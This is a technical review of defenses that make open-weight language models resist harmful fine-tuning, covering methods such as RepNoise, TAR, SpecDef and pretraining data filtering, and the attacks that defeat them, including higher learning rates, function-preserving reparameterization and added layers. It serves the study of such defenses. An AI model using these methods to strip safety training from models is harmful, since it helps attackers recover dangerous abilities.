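For every defense except RepNoise, the last two columns differ by less than three points. An attacker can therefore often get the effect of a long attack in less time. A claim that a defense withstands a given number of training steps means little unless it also covers the learning rates at which the model can still learn.

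Booster and BECON performed almost identically as the number of passes grew. Since Booster works much like BECON's plateau term, BECON's condition-number terms seem to add little against this kind of attack. BECON did much better when harmful examples were mixed with math problems, scoring 3.7 after 20 passes instead of 27.5. This fits the idea that small harmful gradients protect a model mainly when larger, harmless gradients compete with them, although the two tests may also have differed in the amount of harmful data.

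All the increases after five passes came from further training on the same data, as one would expect if a defense had only slowed training. A model that lacks some knowledge could also need many passes to learn it. But BeaverTails scores depend largely on whether a model is willing to answer, so they are a poor measure of how much it knows.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

The largest of these tests ran each attack for longer and also measured general ability. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then attacked the models by training low-rank adapters on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates. This made 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones for comparison.

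The researchers tested each model at 21 points during the attack. A judge model rated its answers to 1,000 harmful questions by how useful they were for the harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured general ability as average accuracy on four standard tests.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release, by an average of 0.372. This alone doesn't show that the defenses failed, because the smallest increase was only 0.022 and a defense can be useful even if harm rises somewhat. The stronger evidence is that on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. In most of the 72 attacks, harm rose during the first pass, as it did in the undefended model.

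The attacked models often remained useful. At the highest rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 protected with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. An attacker would count that as a success, even though its harmfulness was still well below what the undefended Llama-3.1 reached.

The main exception was Zephyr defended with VAA, which trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly and concentrates on the safety examples it currently handles worst. Harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates, the closest result to a plateau in the study. But the immunized model scored only 0.425 on general ability at release, compared with 0.664 for the original Zephyr, so the defense had already made the model much less useful. Zloczower and colleagues could not say whether the protection would survive a longer attack.

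With VAA, Qwen3 collapsed instead. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing. The drop in general ability shows that the model was breaking down rather than becoming safe again. An attacker could also have stopped near the peak, so the final harmfulness score understates the danger.

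CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse before the harm becomes useful, but on Zephyr it caused only a modest decline in general ability. At the highest rate, general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. The attacker ended up with a somewhat weaker model that was about as harmful as the attacked Llama-3.1 models.

These results are evidence against methods that obstruct optimization or try to make refusals hard to train away. They do not test information removal, because none of the six defenses tries to erase harmful representations as RepNoise does, and none filters the pretraining data. One defense was originally designed to make models unlearn biology, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers. The experiments used one random seed and one dataset, and varied the length of training but not the number of examples.

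No one tested an unlimited number of steps either. The attacks by Zloczower and colleagues lasted 3,375 steps, those on TAR lasted 1,000, and those in the comparison of learning rates lasted at most 510. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* was the longest of these, at 10,000 steps. A defense that fails within such a limit is known to fail against that attack, but if it survives, the outcome of further training is unknown.

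### The filtered model

The *Deep Ignorance* model was the only one in these comparisons that had never trained on most of the hazardous text. It was also the slowest to recover in the test by Rosati and colleagues. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, whereas the RepNoise model passed 60% in 30 steps and TAR in 66. It was slower despite starting higher, at 40.8% compared with about 30% for the other two.

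But when the learning rate tripled, the filtered model passed 60% in 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps, using a single learning rate and two stricter versions of the test. The new result does not directly contradict theirs, but it shows how much the apparent strength of filtering depends on the attack and the measure.

This model's unfiltered counterpart scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio after pretraining, so an attack that brings the filtered model to the 60% threshold does more than restore what the filter kept out. The extra points must come from the attacker's data or from practice with the test. Practice plausibly explains much of the gain, because 126 steps is very little training for learning a field of biology, and always choosing the longest answer already scores 46%. The filtered model scored barely more than that,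 47.6%, after 510 steps.

The comparison is also difficult because the filtered model had much less pretraining than Llama and was weaker overall, so it might have learned slowly even without a filter. Rosati and colleagues left its results blank at the three lowest learning rates because its unfiltered counterpart doesn't learn effectively at those rates either. A fair test would run the same attack on both the filtered and unfiltered models and score them on held-out facts. The published comparison lacks both controls, so we can't tell how many of the 126 steps were due to the filter.

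## Whether obstruction can hold against unlimited steps

Testing longer attacks cannot settle whether optimization obstruction would withstand unlimited steps, because every experiment is finite, but mathematics can settle part of the question. Obstruction leaves the harmful knowledge in place, so some setting of the weights gives a low loss on the harmful task, and the attacker only has to reach it.

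### Slow training still ends

Gradient descent is certain to succeed in a finite number of steps if the harmful loss meets two conditions along the attacker's path. Its curvature must stay below some limit σ_max, and its slope must not flatten out while the loss is still high. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition makes the requirement on the slope precise:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*)$$

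Here 𝓛* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. A bowl-shaped loss that curves upward in every direction satisfies this condition, with μ equal to the smallest curvature. Some losses with more complicated shapes satisfy it too. If κ is the ratio σ_max/μ and the attacker uses a learning rate of 1/σ_max, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}^* \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)$$

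Rosati and colleagues use a bound of this kind in their paper on information removal. The factor 1 − 1/κ is below 1 for every finite κ, so the excess loss shrinks toward zero, and removing 99% of it takes at most about 4.6κ steps. An upper bound like this proves that training converges, but it cannot prove that training is slow, which was the flaw in the original case for condition-number immunization.

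Adding a plateau doesn't change this conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues assume a bowl-shaped loss in their theory of BECON, so the harmful gradient can be small far from the minimum but cannot be zero there.

A finite number of steps can still be very large. At one step per second, 4.6κ steps take 53 days if κ is a million and 146 years if κ is a billion. The argument rules out strong resistance under these assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a delay too long for any real attacker, which would be enough for most developers.

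The PL condition can also fail, because the loss of a real network may have high-loss minima and other flat regions. If only the curvature is bounded, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is almost zero in finitely many steps, but the harmful loss there may be high. To hold forever, obstruction would have to make training stall at such a point or prevent it from making any progress.

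### When no learning rate works

Numerical rounding can stop training completely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a training step adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. The same thing happens at the next step, so the weight never changes and recovery time is infinite.

This protection depends on which number format the attacker uses. In the standard 32-bit format, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 65,536 times smaller than in bfloat16, and in a 64-bit format it is smaller still. More precise formats need more memory, but they make the recovery time finite again.

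Divergence sets the other limit. On a bowl-shaped loss, training converges at any learning rate below the point of divergence if the arithmetic is exact. SpecDef pushes the point of divergence below the lowest rate at which the model learns noticeably. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models stop learning below a rate of about 0.000001, and suggest a multiplier of at least a million as a starting point. But they found this minimum rate by experiment, and it depends on the optimizer, the number format and how long the experimenter is willing to wait.

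In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a three-layer network to tell apart points from two intertwined spirals. SpecDef lowered the best learning rate for Adam from 0.01 to 0.0000001, and accuracy after 1,000 passes over the data fell from 81% to 65%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the low limit on the learning rate probably made learning very slow but didn't stop it. Accuracy might have risen much further if training had continued without limit.

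Optimizers that use curvature only partly avoid the problem, because the curvature changes as the weights move. The standard guarantee that Newton's method converges quickly holds only near a minimum, in a region that is smaller when the curvature changes faster. Rosati and colleagues show that SpecDef often makes the curvature change faster. In the spiral experiment, none of the six optimizers they tried scored above 65% after SpecDef, although two had scored only 62% before it.

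### High-loss minima

A developer could instead try to release the model at a local minimum where the harmful loss is high. Small steps in any direction would raise the loss, so gradient descent at a low enough learning rate would stay there forever.

Rosati and colleagues' objections that such minima are rare and hard to find carry less weight if the developer builds one deliberately, as the trapping method tries to do. Their other objection, that noise lets an attacker escape, is more serious. In the standard theory of noisy descent, the expected time to cross a barrier of height B grows roughly as

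$$e^{B/D}$$

where D is the noise level. If the barrier is ten times the noise level, this factor is about 22,000. If it is thirty times the noise level, the factor is about 10 trillion. A high barrier could therefore hold back any real attacker who uses only a little noise, but the expected time is still finite. More noise shortens it dramatically, although too much would also damage the abilities that the attacker wants to keep.

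### Standing still at a saddle

Gradient descent also stops wherever the gradient is exactly zero, whether or not the point is a minimum. Rosati and colleagues' paper on information removal has a simple example, a model with two weights that multiplies its input by ab. The attacker wants it to return the input unchanged, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b)=\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(a,b)=(ab-1)\,(b,\,a)$$

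At (0,0) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. Gradient descent stays there at every learning rate, so recovery time is infinite. Momentum doesn't help, because it only accumulates past gradients, and these are all zero. Random batches don't help either, because the gradient is zero for every example.

But (0,0) is a saddle. The loss rises if a and b move in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction. At the saddle, the Hessian is

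$$H(0,0)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its main directions, are 1 and −1. The negative eigenvalue means any slight movement along the line a = b grows. If both weights start at s instead of zero, each step with learning rate η multiplies s by about 1 + η at first.

If the attacker sets both weights to one millionth and trains with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by 99% in about 155 steps. Starting from one trillionth adds only about 145 steps, because the distance from the saddle grows exponentially. A perturbation with exactly a = −b would lead back to the saddle, but a random one has zero probability of meeting that condition.

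General optimization theory also shows that small random perturbations help gradient descent escape saddle points. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) shows that the starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle, so a random perturbation is very unlikely to land in it. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) finds that plain gradient descent can be extremely slow near saddles, while a version with occasional noise needs only a polynomial number of steps. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) proves that even an infinitesimal perturbation can be enough to escape.

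These results assume that the loss is smooth and curves downward in at least one direction, but some saddles are flatter. With three weights and the loss ½(abc − 1)², the curvature at (0,0,0) is zero in every direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, an attacker needs about 10 million steps to escape if all three weights start at one millionth, but only about 100 if they start at 0.1. A flat saddle may therefore force an attacker to use a larger perturbation, which could damage other abilities in a real model.

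There is also an easier way to remove the obstruction in the two-weight model. When a is zero, changing b doesn't affect any output, so the model behaves exactly the same at (0,1) as at (0,0). Recovery time from (0,0) is infinite, but from (0,1) a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 reaches (1,1), where the loss is zero.

It would also be hard to release a language model at an exact stationary point. The last layer multiplies the final activations h by a matrix to get a score for each token. For one training token, the gradient with respect to that matrix is

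$$(p-e_y)\,h^\top$$

where p contains the predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. In standard models, normalization keeps h away from zero. The gradient is then zero only if the model already gives the right token a probability of 1, in which case the attacker has nothing left to teach it. Gradients from different examples could still cancel, but only for a particular dataset, and the attacker chooses the data.

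### Two limits on controlling curvature

Obstruction might slow training enough to make it take centuries, even if it cannot stop training forever. In the *Limits* paper, Rosati and colleagues prove two theorems that make such a delay unlikely for defenses based on high curvature.

According to one theorem, a developer who wants to raise a network's largest curvature without limit, while leaving its outputs essentially unchanged, has to do so by changing the weight matrices. The theorem applies to networks that alternate weight matrices with fixed activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations between layers. It assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the activation functions do not noticeably amplify differences, and that their first two derivatives are similarly limited.

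The blocks of the Hessian are built from factors that come from the data, the activation functions and the weights. The proof's assumptions limit what the data and activation functions can contribute, so only the weights can make the curvature arbitrarily large, though other components can still add a bounded amount. The researchers argue that the result extends to transformers, since normalization and similar operations also have limited effects, and that exceptions would need "a very exotic architecture".

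The other theorem limits how expensive the defense is to undo. Suppose a network has n weight matrices and their largest singular value is M. An attacker can then build a network that computes the same function, has at most (k − 1)n additional layers, and has no singular value above

$$M^{1/k}$$

If M is a million, a network with twice as many layers brings it down to 1,000, and one with six times as many brings it down to 10. The defender gains little from a larger multiplier, because raising M from a million to a trillion only doubles the k the attacker needs to reach the same singular value.

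Anyone who recognized SpecDef's inserted layers could already undo it easily by merging them with their neighbors. The theorem matters because it also covers versions that conceal the change. However, it applies only to singular values and doesn't prove that training returns to its original speed, so the researchers tested this with experiments.

### What it costs to undo

SpecDef was first applied to a single layer of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B. Without countermeasures, training diverged within ten steps. To pass 60% on WMDP-Bio, the attack needed one additional layer when the multiplier was 100,000, two when it was a million, and three when it was a billion.

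An attack required far more resources when SpecDef covered the whole network. The researchers tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model with 360 million parameters that refuses harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning could remove the original model's refusals within ten steps. SpecDef inserted layers that increased the model to 876 million parameters. The table shows roughly how much larger the attacker then had to make the defended model.

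| Multiplier α | Increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | 10 times |

At the highest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The paper gives a total of 4.99 billion parameters for this case, only 5.7 times 876 million. It says the figures ignore some layers, which may explain the difference.

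The researchers attribute the difference to the way the effects of high singular values multiply across layers. A network can tolerate moderately high singular values in one or two layers, but when every layer has them, the activations and gradients become very large.

These requirements are small in absolute terms, since 9.3 gigabytes fits on many consumer graphics cards. For a model with 120 billion parameters, a tenfold increase would mean more than a trillion parameters, which would put the attack out of reach for most individuals, but nobody has measured the increase at that size. Protecting every layer would also require ordinary users to run a model more than twice as large as the original.

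### Methods outside the theorems

The *Limits* paper claims at one point that its attack works on any method that maximizes training time on unsafe objectives, but its appendix supports a narrower conclusion. Rosati and colleagues examined the weight matrices of models protected by RepNoise, TAR and several unlearning methods, and found singular values close to those of the original model, with none above about 15. These defenses had not inflated the curvature, so the theorems do not rule them out as a class.

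The defenses seem instead to create flat regions in the loss for particular harmful data. When RepNoise and two of the unlearning methods resisted an attack, the gradient became small and the loss stopped changing. That protection disappeared after a mild reparameterization that preserved the model's function. Before the change, the RepNoise model was at 46% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. Afterward, it passed 60% in 26 steps. The undefended model also became faster, from 100 steps to 20, so RepNoise kept almost none of its advantage. With six of the seven defenses tested this way, the model passed 60% on average within 200 steps. The exception was TAR, where at least one run diverged.

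A developer can also raise the condition number by lowering the smallest curvature instead of raising the largest. The theorems don't cover this, but the finite-steps argument does, as long as the smallest curvature stays above zero.

Contractive training is an exception, since more steps would not help the attacker if the contraction held everywhere. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* tested CLAMP, a contractive method, on an image generator that attackers fine-tuned to imitate five artists. In the original setting, the protected model's imitations scored on average 30% lower for similarity than an unprotected model's. That gap shrank to 9% when the attacker used ten times the learning rate, and to 10% under a function-preserving reparameterization. The contraction evidently depended on how the attacker trained.

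The theorems also do not cover methods that make harmful training ruin the model. But an attacker with enough harmless data can train for harm and general ability at once, and the finite-steps argument applies to the combined loss if that loss meets the same conditions.

Knowledge left in the weights can also be reached without gradient training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found this for models protected with TAR and SEAM.

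### Where a delay is enough

Many developers don't need a defense with infinite recovery time. In what Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the defense. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its customer service records, using ordinary settings and stopping when the model does the job. If losing the safety training would take 5,000 steps and the company trains for 500, a finite delay is enough. The researchers also include reinforcement learning that accidentally rewards unsafe behavior, and developers who want to show they acted responsibly.

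A defense for this purpose has to allow harmless training. That rules out SpecDef in its current form but not BECON, whose protection was also strongest when harmful examples were a small part of the data.

In the security regime, a delay only makes the attack more expensive. Obstruction can still stop people with little money or skill, especially if undoing it requires a much larger model, but Rosati and colleagues conclude that it would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. Testing should therefore distinguish the two regimes. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing defenses, includes both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning.

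The fine-tuning that breaks a defense also has to be done only once, because whoever does it can publish the altered weights for others to download. A defense that stops 99 out of 100 attackers therefore offers little protection if the remaining one shares the weights.

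## Whether removal can hold against unlimited steps

Fine-tuning can't recover a safe's code from a model that never saw it, whereas an obstructed model still contains the information. Removal that leaves a model as if it had never seen the code holds against unlimited training steps, but only if the attacker's data don't supply the missing information.

### A guarantee for facts the attacker does not have

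Let Y be the right answer to a question about a removed fact, W the released weights, D all the data the attacker trains on, and W_T the weights after T steps. Training computes W_T from W, D and some random choices that have nothing to do with Y. The data processing inequality therefore gives

$$I(Y;W_T) \le I(Y;W,D)$$

If W and D together contain no information about Y, the right-hand side is zero for any T. The model's expected score on a question with four equally likely answers then stays at 25% after any amount of training. The proof doesn't depend on the optimizer, the learning rate or the curvature, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. Deeb and Roger could therefore treat any score above chance on their held-out facts as evidence that the facts were still in the weights.

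W and D together must be independent of Y, which is a stronger condition than each being independent of Y separately. Suppose the weights contain the sum of the safe's code and a random four-digit number (dropping any fifth digit), and one of the attacker's documents contains the random number. Neither alone reveals anything about the code, but subtracting the random number from the sum recovers it. In a real model, two permitted findings might together imply a removed one.

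A small leak does little harm. If W and D together contain δ bits of information about Y, and Y has k equally likely values, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits the expected accuracy to

$$\frac{1}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{\delta\ln 2}{2}}$$

With four options and a hundredth of a bit, the limit is 31%, however long the attacker trains.

Real filters probably leak more than that for some facts. Before any attack, the more strictly filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues correctly answered 34.7% of the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. The filter may have missed some documents, or the model may have worked out some answers from ordinary biology. Either way, the guarantee wouldn't cover those questions.

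### The cost of learning afresh

Once D contains the missing knowledge, the guarantee no longer applies. The attacker can teach it to any model that is still trainable, and the argument that slow training ends in finitely many steps applies whether the model lacks the knowledge or only suppresses it.

Removal alone can delay an attacker by at most the time needed to teach the subject to an otherwise identical model that never learned it. If a defended model takes longer to learn the subject, something must be obstructing its training.

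This ceiling is far below the cost of training a model from scratch, because the model lacks only the removed information. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU hours to pretrain each of their models, which would cost around $62,000 at $4 an hour. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run of the 10,000-step attack used by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. The filtered models withstood that attack, but a run a hundred times as long would still cost less than a tenth as much as pretraining.

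Maiwald and colleagues measured how much computing it takes to teach a model what was filtered out of its pretraining data. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as other models learn from text. They pretrained models with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered ones did. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took at most 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or under $80 of computing. The fine-tuning used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the pretraining total. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is small for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

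It is unclear whether this cost will become a real barrier for larger models. In the protein models, it rose from less than half an exaFLOP at 150 million weights to more than 4 at 650 million and at least 14 at 3 billion. Pretraining cost rose more slowly, in proportion to size, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. But each protein model was trained only once, and experiments on text suggest the opposite trend.

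Those experiments come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained language models from scratch after removing the most medical fifth of the data. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical research text, each model needed to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text. They also tested three stronger defenses. One applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining. Another, token filtering, hid individual medical words from the model instead of dropping whole documents. The third, DETER, added one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 steps of pretraining. Casper and colleagues had suggested in their paper on open problems that defenses might work better if developers applied them during pretraining.

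| Defense | Tokens to recover, 113 million weights | Tokens to recover, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering + RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

With document filtering alone, the larger model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smaller one, although its pretraining was about nine times as long. Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

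A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is surely too little text to teach medicine. Much of the fall in loss probably came from adapting to the style of PubMed text, which the unfiltered model had not been fine-tuned on either. The table is therefore better evidence of how soon the loss recovers than of how soon a model could answer medical questions.

DETER took 20 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone, so a defense can delay an attacker longer than filtering does. Part of the difference may come from removing more knowledge, because gradient ascent can suppress medical knowledge that slipped through the filter. But token filtering, which also removes more medical knowledge, only doubled the number of tokens. The rest of DETER's advantage probably comes from obstructing optimization, and a different attack might remove that obstruction. Glarou and Jaggi do not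 determine the cause. They searched for the attacker's best learning rate but did not try reparameterizing the models.

How little a model seems to know at release is a poor guide to how long it takes to teach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) estimate that their largest token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was 1/30. Token filtering was more than 200 times as effective by that measure, but when Glarou and Jaggi attacked their own models, it lasted about twice as long as document filtering.

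### When permitted data fill the gap

An attacker may not need the removed data if the harmful knowledge can be inferred from the data the developer kept. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill may be an example, since most of it probably came from general training on code. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter, and they cite experiments in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data.

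One test of the protein models was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by rank correlation with laboratory results. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-weight model only on non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model without using any of the data the filter had removed.

But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model. The gap between the two models was about 0.116 before fine-tuning and 0.091 after both were fine-tuned, so most of the filtered model's gain came from getting better at the task in general. Maiwald and colleagues also found that when they excluded only some families of viruses, the models got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. Knowledge of one family was a poor substitute for knowledge of another, which is encouraging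 for removal. The researchers suggest controlling access to the data as well as filtering it.

### What zero information cannot certify

Even if a model contains no harmful information at release, that alone doesn't guarantee slow recovery. Rosati and colleagues proved this in October 2026, in their paper on information removal. They define a certificate as a guaranteed minimum recovery time that depends only on some measured property γ of the released model:

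$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta)$$

The paper proves that a certificate based on mutual information alone cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one step. For example, a developer could not certify on that basis that any model with zero mutual information takes at least 1,000 steps to recover.

A function-preserving reparameterization changes a model's weights without changing its outputs. The earlier model, which multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if a is 10 and b is 0.1. Anyone can convert one version into the other, so they contain the same information. But they respond differently to training, just as a layer does before and after SpecDef splits it.

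More generally, suppose an attacker multiplies the weights by an invertible matrix A that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Gradient descent on the new weights then has the same effect as this update on the old ones:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

In the two-weight example, this amounts to giving each weight its own learning rate. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 makes steps 100 times smaller in a and 100 times larger in b.

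Mutual information is the same for every version of the model, so a certificate based on it must promise the same recovery time for all of them. If a model takes 1,000 steps to recover as released and 10 steps after a reparameterization, the certificate can promise at most 10. Rosati and colleagues call this the certificate ceiling:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{g}\ \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta);\mathcal{A})$$

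Here T_g ranges over the function-preserving reparameterizations. A ceiling can still be high, because every version of a model might be slow to train. Ruling out a useful certificate therefore also required a model that contains no information and recovers quickly.

Their example has a single weight. The input X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer Y is equal to X, and the model computes

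$$Z=aX$$

The developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is always zero, so Z has no information about Y for any decoder to extract. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a gradient of −1 at a = 0. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 brings a to 1 and the loss to zero.

The same thing can happen with perfectly filtered data. A developer could give the model a second set of weights for some useful task and train only those, using only safe data. The released weights would then be independent of the harmful dataset and the model would be useful, but it could still learn the harmful task in one step.

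Recovery is fast because erasing *a* removed the answer but not the feature that the task needs, which in this case is the input itself. Larger models have the same problem. Suppose a final layer computes a weighted sum of fixed features from the layers below, and the developer erases it by setting its weights to zero. The output's sensitivity to each weight depends only on the corresponding feature, which the erasure did not change, so the layer responds to training exactly as it did before.

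The guarantee for unseen facts still holds, as a small change to the example shows. Let Y equal sX, where s is either 1 or −1 and the weights contain no information about which. This lack of information fully protects against an attacker with no labeled examples, who will be right only half the time however long they train. It gives almost no protection against an attacker with one correctly labeled example, which is enough to learn s in a single step.

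Rosati and colleagues also tested zero-information releases on Pythia-160M, a small language model equipped to sort news articles into four topics. Every version gave the same constant output, and the versions differed only in the scale of the features that fed the erased layer. At full scale, the median run passed 70% accuracy after one training step. It took 51 steps at a twentieth of that scale and 306 at a fiftieth, and no run succeeded within 500 steps at 0.015 of full scale. But an attacker could restore the fast recovery exactly by raising the learning rate, so the delay was only weak obstruction.

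### The order of training

The paper's other theoretical result is that models with the same information can recover at different speeds because of the order in which they saw their training data. The model is again a single weight, θ, which starts at zero and serves directly as the model's prediction. One harmful example has the label Y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and all the safe examples have the label 0. With learning rate η, the harmful example moves the weight to ηY, and each safe example after it multiplies the weight by 1 − η. If n safe examples follow, the released weight is

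$$\theta=\eta(1-\eta)^{n}\,Y$$

The sign of this weight reveals Y for every n, so the weight contains the full bit of information about the label. But as n grows, the weight approaches zero and the harmful loss rises toward that of a model that never saw the harmful example.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the attacker trains on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss falls to 0.005. If the harmful example came last, the attack takes 16 steps. If ten safe examples followed it, the attack takes 22 steps, the same as for a model that had never seen the harmful example.

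Recovery time thus doesn't show whether the model retains one bit of information or none. That bit would let an attacker who doesn't know the label Y read it from the sign of the weight without any training, but it doesn't help an attacker who already has the label.

Experiments on Pythia-160M had similar results. Rosati and colleagues inserted a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a longer run of other training, then measured how long the model took to relearn the task. Relearning tended to be faster when the block came later. Most of the change came near the end of the run for sorting news articles, and the effect was smaller for writing short descriptions from data. These experiments did not measure mutual information, so the claim that order matters at equal information rests on the one-weight proof.

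### A scrubbed model that recovered in 25 steps

The researchers tested reparameterization after unlearning on BERT-Tiny, the same kind of small model as in the self-destructing experiment. They taught it to sort news into four topics and then scrubbed its ability to tell two of them apart. Accuracy on those two fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between them. A simple decoder could extract less information about the topic from the scrubbed model's last layer than from a randomly initialized network's last layer.

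The scrubbed model took 252 steps on average to recover. For one of the three training seeds, Rosati and colleagues also attacked a reparameterized copy with identical outputs and activations. The copy recovered in 25 steps, compared with 280 for the original.

In a control experiment, a pretrained BERT-Tiny that had never learned the news topics reached the same threshold in 75 steps, while a randomly initialized one had not reached it after 1,000. Learning the topics for the first time therefore took the pretrained model less than a third as long as recovering them took the scrubbed model, so missing information cannot account for all of the scrubbed model's delay. Obstruction probably caused most of it, which would explain why a reparameterization could remove the delay.

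The comparison has weaknesses. The control was much less accurate than the scrubbed model on the two topics that were supposed to remain (34% versus 96%), so the two models were not closely matched. The drop from 280 to 25 steps comes from a single seed. Both models recovered fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tested, and a still higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

### The Deep Ignorance models reexamined

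Rosati and colleagues then applied the idea to the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions in a single pass of 293 updates. They kept another 100 questions for testing and ran every attack with three seeds. One reparameterization sped up training of the filtered model, and another slowed down training of the unfiltered one. The table gives the median number of steps until accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%, and the average accuracy at the end.

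| Model | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, the sped-up filtered model matched the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported for the filtered models is an artifact of parameterization, and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once parameterization is taken into account. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit this conclusion to these runs and this budget, and add that filtering can still be useful.

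The experiment partly supports this. The filtered model gained almost nine points on the held-out questions from a change that added no data and left its outputs the same. Some of its original slowness was therefore due to obstruction, which an attacker could easily remove. Slowing the unfiltered model also shows that slow recovery does not prove that a model lacks the information, although an attacker would have no reason to slow it down this way.

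The stronger claim does not follow, because the unfiltered model still scored six points higher on the held-out questions, the only ones that can show what a model already knew. With 100 questions, a single score has a standard error of about five points, so the true difference could be zero or twice as large.

The comparison also lacks a run in which the unfiltered model was sped up. The reasoning behind the certificate ceiling implies that each model should be compared at its fastest. If a reparameterization also sped up the unfiltered model, the gap might reappear.

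Shortcuts in the test could explain much of the improvement. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions without seeing the question. Before any attack, the filtered model scored 34.7% on the remaining questions and the unfiltered model 43.2%. If each model had learned only to answer all 405 guessable questions correctly, they would have scored about 55% and 61% on the whole test. After the attack, the sped-up filtered model scored 54% on the held-out questions and the unfiltered model 60%.

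The match may be a coincidence, since there were so few held-out questions, but it fits an attack that taught both models how to take this test without changing the difference in their knowledge. General practice with multiple-choice questions would not have been enough. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on almost 99,000 questions from another test, scores on the harder WMDP-Bio questions rose by only about two points. Some real biology may also have carried over from the training questions to the held-out ones, because WMDP-Bio questions overlap in content, which is why Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates before using them.

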